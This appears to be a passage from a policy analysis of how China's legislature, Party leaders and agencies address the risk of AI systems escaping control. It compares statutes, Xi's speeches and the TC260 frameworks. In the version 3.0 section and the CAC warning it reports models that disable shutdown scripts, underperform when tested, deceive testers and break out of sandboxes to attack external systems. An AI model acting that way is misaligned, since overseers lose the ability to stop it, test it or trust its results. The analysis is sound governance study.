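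The Emergency Response Law might cover an escaped model. Article 2 defines an emergency as a natural disaster, accident, public health incident or public security incident that happens suddenly, causes or may cause serious harm to society, and needs an emergency response. A blackout caused by an AI system would probably qualify as an accident. It is less clear whether the law would cover a model that had copied itself to a stranger's server but harmed nobody. The words "may cause" allow officials to act before harm occurs, but they would first have to recognise the copy as an emergency, and none of the four categories refers to software.

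The Standing Committee can move quickly on a new subject. At the same session it passed a law against cross-border corruption, less than eleven weeks after the bill's first reading on 25 August. If the cabinet submitted a finished AI bill, the legislature might be able to pass it in less than a year.

### Rules for driverless cars

The draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law treats AI very differently from Article 20, with a chapter on autonomous vehicles. Most of its 170 articles cover other matters, such as drink-driving and electric bicycles. The justice minister, He Rong, presented the draft to the Standing Committee on behalf of the State Council on 25 August 2026. Zheng Zhifeng, a law professor in Chongqing, told China Youth Daily that this would be the first time a Chinese law recognised autonomous vehicles as legal.

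The draft defines an autonomous vehicle as one that takes over all of the driving, continuously and automatically, under the conditions it was designed for. Assisted driving helps a human with part of the task, and a car with only that function stays under the ordinary rules. The main provisions on autonomous vehicles, as Beijing News reports them, are:

- A vehicle must pass a test of whether it follows traffic rules, and its owner must register it, before it goes on the road.
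- The manufacturer or importer must make sure that the autonomous function cannot switch on outside its design conditions.
- Nobody may alter the function without authorisation.
- If the vehicle breaks a traffic rule while driving itself, the manufacturer or importer takes the penalty, unless it can prove that the autonomous function was not to blame.
- After an accident, the police can obtain the vehicle's data.

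Legal Daily reports that another provision bars internet platforms from using algorithms to force drivers and couriers to break traffic rules, or to tolerate such violations.

These rules contain much of what a law on loss of control would need. The draft names who is responsible, requires a test before use, makes the company build in a technical limit, and gives investigators access to the records. The burden of proof is especially important because the manufacturer knows far more than the police about why its software ran a red light, just as a frontier developer knows far more than any regulator about its own systems.

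A car is also a much easier subject, because engineers can list the roads, speeds and weather it was designed for. Nobody can write a comparable list for a general-purpose model, since users may ask it to do almost anything.

### What this method leaves uncovered

According to AI Safety in China, the Cybersecurity Law amendment is part of a wider strategy of putting AI provisions into existing laws instead of passing a separate AI law. The road draft suggests that this method can produce binding duties, so the method does not explain why Article 20 has none. In the Cybersecurity Law's chapter on network operations, lawmakers could have added a short clause requiring developers to contain powerful models during testing. In the chapter on monitoring and emergency response, they could have added another requiring a report when a model evaded its operator. Both clauses would have fit what Wang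 Xiang described as the amendment's "small incision" approach (小切口).

The method suits driverless cars better, because the draft road law only has to substitute the manufacturer for the driver. No ministry has an equally obvious reason to ask for a rule on a model that resists shutdown in its developer's laboratory.

As a result, none of these measures requires a Chinese developer to keep a reliable way to shut down an unreleased model, or to tell anyone that the model has tried to prevent a shutdown. They also do not expressly authorize any official to suspend a model's development. The legislature could fill these gaps by amending the Cybersecurity Law again, but the last amendment took more than three years from the CAC's first public draft to the final vote.

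## Is the National People's Congress ahead of China's Party and government?

China's Party and government are well ahead of the NPC in naming the risk that an AI system could escape its operators. Xi Jinping, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and TC260, the standards committee that works under the CAC, have all raised that possibility in public, but no text the NPC has passed describes it. Their lead is much smaller on binding duties and on the power to stop a system.

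### What Party leaders have said

In July 2024 the Party's Central Committee held its third plenum, a meeting that traditionally sets the direction of economic policy. The committee's decision included a call to "establish an AI safety oversight system" (建立人工智能安全监管制度). The phrase appears next to cybersecurity in a passage on public safety, and the passage does not specify which dangers the system should cover.

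On 25 April 2025 Xi led a Politburo study session on AI. An outside expert usually lectures the Party's top officials at these sessions, and the topic can signal the leadership's priorities, according to CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026). Xi spoke of unprecedented risks and asked for faster work on AI laws and for systems of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. His stated goal was "safe, reliable and controllable" AI, the ambiguous official formula. Despite his request for faster lawmaking, the State Council dropped the AI law's title from its annual legislative plan the next month.

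Xi came closer to the subject on 30 January 2026, at a session on "future industries". Rebecca Arcesati notes in DigiChina that he warned about loss of control over future technologies in general. The warning was not the main theme, and Xinhua's *Xi urges breakthroughs in development of industries of the future* (2026) led with China's comparative advantages and the need for breakthroughs.

Xi applied the term to AI at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. In Xinhua's Chinese text of the speech, he said that the faster AI advances, the more promptly countries must improve their measures to prevent loss of control (防范失控的措施越要及时完善). The official English version, Xi's *Full text* (2026), has "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", which sounds more like routine maintenance. The Chinese wording emphasizes more strongly the danger that safeguards will fall behind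 the technology. Xi also called for AI to always remain under human control (始终处于人类控制之下).

The speech came four days before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, so it was not a response to that disclosure. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, also in the DigiChina forum, points out that Xi had given AI safety more attention than usual at a national science conference a few days earlier. Chinese leaders had tended to mention safety only in passing or at the end of their remarks.

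Party media took up the subject quickly after the disclosure. On 24 July the website of *Qiushi*, the Party's main theory journal, published a commentary by Zhong Yan on who should be blamed if AI escapes control. Zhong quoted Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance of complete loss of control, cited Yann LeCun's opposing view, and concluded that more and more people regard the risk as real. But Zhong presented the attack as proof that America's market-led policy can make AI go wrong. Chinese officials may find it easier to discuss loss of control while the examples are American.

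### TC260's three frameworks

TC260 has published an *AI Safety Governance Framework* each September since 2024. The series is the clearest record of how Chinese technical officials understand the risk, and it began almost two years before Xi's speech.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024), released on 9 September 2024, was meant to carry out Xi's diplomatic initiative on global AI governance. It listed AI escaping human control as a possible future danger, among the ethical risks of using the technology. Version 2.0, released on 15 September 2025, made preventing loss of control one of the framework's governing principles. In China Daily (2025), Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory called the move from preventing risks in general to keeping technology under human control a "major leap".

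*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes what that principle meant in practice. An appendix to version 2.0 recommends that people keep the final say at critical stages of an AI system's operation. For extreme situations, it suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control", which is close to the idea behind the American kill-switch bill. Lieu and Moran's bill would fine a developer without a working switch, but a Chinese developer could disregard TC260's suggestion without breaking any law.

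| | Version 1.0, 2024 | Version 2.0, 2025 | Version 3.0, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | A possible future risk | A governing principle | The same principle, with agents as the main example |
| Other main subjects | Technical flaws and risks in use | Adds open-source models, jobs and knowledge of weapons | Adds separate sections on agents and on robots |
| Grading of risk | No detailed system | By use, level of intelligence and scale | The same three factors |
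| Legal force | None | None | None |

#### Self-improvement and shutdown in version 3.0

TC260 released version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026, after the summer's incidents. The CAC guided the work, and its data and technology centre helped to write the framework, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says that AI already shows a self-accelerating trend of autonomous learning and "recursive self-improvement" (自我递归提升). It calls for vigilance about whether the trend's speed and direction will go beyond what people can foresee and control. This is a strong statement for an official Chinese document, because it treats self-improvement as something that has begun.

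The principle on loss of control, "trustworthy application and preventing loss of control" (可信应用、防范失控), calls for stronger prevention of prominent risks such as agents' behaviour getting out of control. Its last sentence repeats word for word a passage on laws, monitoring, early warning, emergency response and human control from Xi's July speech. The wording reached this technical document within two months.

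The most useful part for judging what the drafters had in mind is their list of technical flaws. One entry covers models that, in order to finish a task, obtain permissions or outside resources without authorisation, deceive their testers, hide their real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. A box beside it gives three examples that the drafters attribute to industry reports:

- a model told to shut down kept working by altering or disabling the shutdown script
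- a model that recognised a test deliberately performed worse, or disguised what it had done
- a model trying to raise its test score broke out of its isolated environment and into a real external system

The first two closely match triggers in the AI Kill Switch Act, and the third resembles the Hugging Face attack. The document concludes that such behaviour makes it harder to control a system, interrupt it or trust its test results. This concern is clearly distinct from concerns about political content or imported chips.

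#### Agents and grading

The section on agents focuses less on escape. It covers misuse of identity and permissions, faulty reasoning and planning, compromised tools, and corrupted or stolen memory. Many of these are ordinary security problems in which an outsider hijacks the agent, but the entry on planning also includes an agent that misunderstands its instructions or strays from them. A later entry describes an agent that forms an intention to attack while pursuing a legitimate task, which is much closer to what happened in the summer.

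Version 3.0 also has a nine-page appendix on managing the risks of agents. TC260 had already studied the subject in a 90-page report, which AI Safety in China summarises. TC260 identified 11 threats, mostly near-term ones such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, but its remedies included limiting agents' autonomy and giving people ways to intervene.

TC260 grades risk by where and how widely people use a system and how intelligent it is. Developers and regulators are supposed to match the safeguards to the grade. CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) presents this matching as one of the main changes in emphasis from earlier versions.

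The third factor, scale of use, works badly for an unreleased model. Its scale of use is close to zero, which would lower its grade just when its developer is finding out what it can do. The second factor should raise the grade, so a sensible assessor could still give a powerful unreleased model a high one. Much depends on how the formal grading standard combines the three factors. TC260 began organising that standard ten days after version 2.0 came out.

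The framework does have one advantage over the CAC's binding rules. Its safety guidelines cover research and development as well as deployment, operation and use, while the binding rules mostly apply only once the public can use a service.

#### A yardstick without penalties

Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, acknowledged to the state broadcaster CCTV that version 3.0 is guidance, not mandatory law. But Wen said regulators can use it as a standard for judging companies, and argued that following it would win users' trust. Regulators' judgment is probably the stronger incentive, since a company that needs the CAC's cooperation to launch a product has good reason to follow its recommendations.

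Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards faster than the United States does. They note that TC260 published a draft list of standards four months after version 1.0, and that China had finalised some of them by the following autumn. But their examples concern labels on AI-generated content, and the CAC has always regulated content. China's 2025 standards on generative AI left out the long-term risks that TC260 had mentioned earlier, so the guidance on loss of control has not yet become a binding standard.

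Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the frameworks let the CAC keep its influence without rushing into new binding rules. The argument is about version 2.0 and predates the CAC's binding rule on AI companions, but it still describes the agency's approach to frontier models fairly well.

### The CAC's warning

On 1 September 2026, two weeks before version 3.0 came out, the CAC made its most direct public statement on the subject. Guangming Online's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) reports that Wang Lihong, a deputy head of the CAC's cybersecurity bureau, listed five AI risks at a press conference. The second was an emerging "extreme loss-of-control risk" (极端失控风险). Wang cited recent cases at several technology giants in which agents under test bypassed their sandboxes and attacked real systems outside, and called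 for high vigilance.

This is strong evidence, because an official of the lead regulator used the specific term and described the behaviour. However, Wang put this behaviour under the same heading as a form of misuse, models that make hacking easier for people. The other four risks were unreliable technology, insecure agents, harmful uses, and the "technological hegemony" of certain countries. Wang announced no new duty for developers.

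### Reasons not to read too much into this

In a 24 November 2025 report, CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, ranked loss of control over artificial general intelligence as a medium-to-low priority. According to AI Safety in China, CAICT set priorities by how severe a harm would be, how likely it is, and how mature the technology behind it is. It gave higher priority to data leaks from chatbots in certain industries, which are far less severe but already likely.

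Much of the result comes from the method, which gives a risk from a technology that doesn't exist yet low scores on both likelihood and maturity, however bad it would be. A government that followed the ranking strictly would prepare late. CAICT did recommend long-term monitoring and technical preparation. It also observed that Chinese tests mostly check whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign tests focus more on frontier risks.

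CAICT's ranking came before the incidents of 2026 and does not bind the CAC. The *Asia Society* report on the Shanghai conference is harder to dismiss as outdated, because Alvin Wang Graylin gathered its evidence in the week of Xi's speech. Because regulators were still occupied mainly with content, Graylin advised that proposals to China about loss of control were unlikely to make much progress, and that proposals about criminals or terrorists using AI had better prospects. Another contributor, Paul Triolo, heard a leading safety researcher joke that Xi's remarks on safety "could have been written by me". Both observations can be true, because a leader's speech may take months to change what regulators do. Most of Graylin's conversations also took place before OpenAI's disclosure and the CAC's warning.

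According to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, Chinese experts and companies were still mostly concerned in the spring with American chip restrictions, model filing, content compliance and copyright. Some asked why the United States, which lacks a basic federal framework for AI, should lead a conversation about AI safety.

#### What did Xi mean?

Arcesati doubts that Xi shares alignment researchers' concerns but sees one clue that he might. Xi referred to "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险), and "inherent" could mean flaws in the design of models themselves. A Xinhua commentary published three days after the speech suggests a more ordinary meaning, since it illustrates the phrase with technological ethics, data security and systems of regulation.

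Version 3.0 supports Arcesati's reading better. TC260 uses the same two words, "inherent" and "secondary", as headings in its list of risks. It puts models that deceive testers or refuse instructions under "inherent", and its description of "secondary" risks includes AI escaping human control. Xi's speechwriters may well have taken the phrase from TC260's earlier work. But Xi may not have had those particular entries in mind, since both headings also cover many familiar problems, such as biased data and effects on society.

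Lu thinks Chinese leaders treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while those models lagged behind the frontier, and have more reason to care now that the models are approaching it. She also thinks Beijing wants credibility with foreign audiences who worry about AI, but leaves open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China expects practical results, probably more testing of models' abilities before release and stricter limits on what companies may release.

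The concern is probably real among the technical officials, because the examples in version 3.0 are too specific to be there only for diplomatic effect. It is more doubtful that the concern outranks other aims, since the same document calls promoting AI innovation the "first priority" (第一要务). In CNR's report, Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC centre that helped draft the document, said China still lacks tests for contaminated training data, for backdoors in open-source components and for the strength of safety guardrails. Wang did not list tests of whether a model resists shutdown.

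### The four tests applied

China's Party leaders and its government agencies do different things, so the table separates them.

| Test | NPC and its Standing Committee | Party leaders | Government and agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who names the risk? | No enacted text does | Xi, July 2026 | TC260 from 2024; the CAC in May and September 2026 |
| Who orders it studied? | Research on AI legislation in general | Calls for oversight, July 2024, and for monitoring and early warning, April 2025 | TC260's call for research on rules for catastrophic risks, September 2026 |
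| Who imposes binding duties? | General cybersecurity duties only | No one directly | Duties on public AI services and ethics reviews of research, none written for loss of control |
| Who creates a power to stop a system? | No one | No one | The CAC can halt some public services; no express power over unreleased models |

The Party and government are clearly ahead on the first test. TC260 named the risk in 2024, and Xi Jinping has since done so in public. The second test is closer than it looks. Party leaders have asked for monitoring of AI risks in general, and TC260 recommends research into shared rules for catastrophic ones, but neither is an order to a named agency to study how a model might escape. The NPC's strongest claim to being ahead is the five-year plan it approved in March 2026, which includes early warning and emergency response, but Xi had asked for both almost a year earlier.

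On the third and fourth tests, the agencies are ahead of the legislature on AI as a whole but barely ahead on loss of control. If a company's unreleased model disables a shutdown script, there is at most a recommendation on the subject. The draft traffic law might eventually put the legislature ahead on controlling driverless cars, though the State Council wrote that bill too.

### Can a legislature lead if the Party directs it?

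The Party directs both the NPC and the CAC, so there is a good case that it makes no sense to ask whether the NPC is ahead of the other two. As evidence, TC260 copied Xi's sentence into its framework, and the NPC's English website carries his speech. If Xi wanted the same sentence in a statute, the Standing Committee would be very unlikely to refuse.

But a policy that has been announced and not legislated is still incomplete, because a statute could add three things that speeches, frameworks and departmental rules cannot easily provide.

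The first is a penalty that a large developer would notice, such as a criminal charge for concealing that a model had escaped, or a fine proportional to the developer's revenue. Chinese companies mostly obey the CAC when they want to launch a product, but the threat of a blocked launch is weaker against a developer deciding whether to report an embarrassing test result that no official knows about.

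The second is jurisdiction. According to CNR, version 3.0 shares responsibility among government, companies, industry bodies, the public and international partners. That may be reasonable for everyday work, but it doesn't settle who takes charge if a model escapes. The CAC, the industry ministry and the police could all claim the case, or each could wait for another to act. Party leaders could settle this with a phone call once they heard about the escape, so a law would matter most in the hours before that.

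The objection is strongest against the third, a legal power to suspend a model. The CAC stopped DiDi from registering new users before anyone had settled the extent of its authority, and it could probably stop a dangerous model in the same way. Zhou Hui, who wants the State Council to have an explicit power of suspension, replies that a statute would set the criteria beforehand, so developers would know what would trigger a suspension and officials would know when they were expected to act. Zhou also wants AI law to restrain public bodies as well as private ones from using AI to expand their power improperly, and an agency is unlikely to issue a rule that restrains itself in this way.

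The second reply is weaker, because Chinese courts answer to the Party and a statutory limit on the State Council would be difficult to enforce. Clear criteria would still be useful. An official who wrongly suspends a leading company's model damages an industry that the leadership calls a priority. Without a law specifying when officials should act, waiting for instructions may be safer for their careers.
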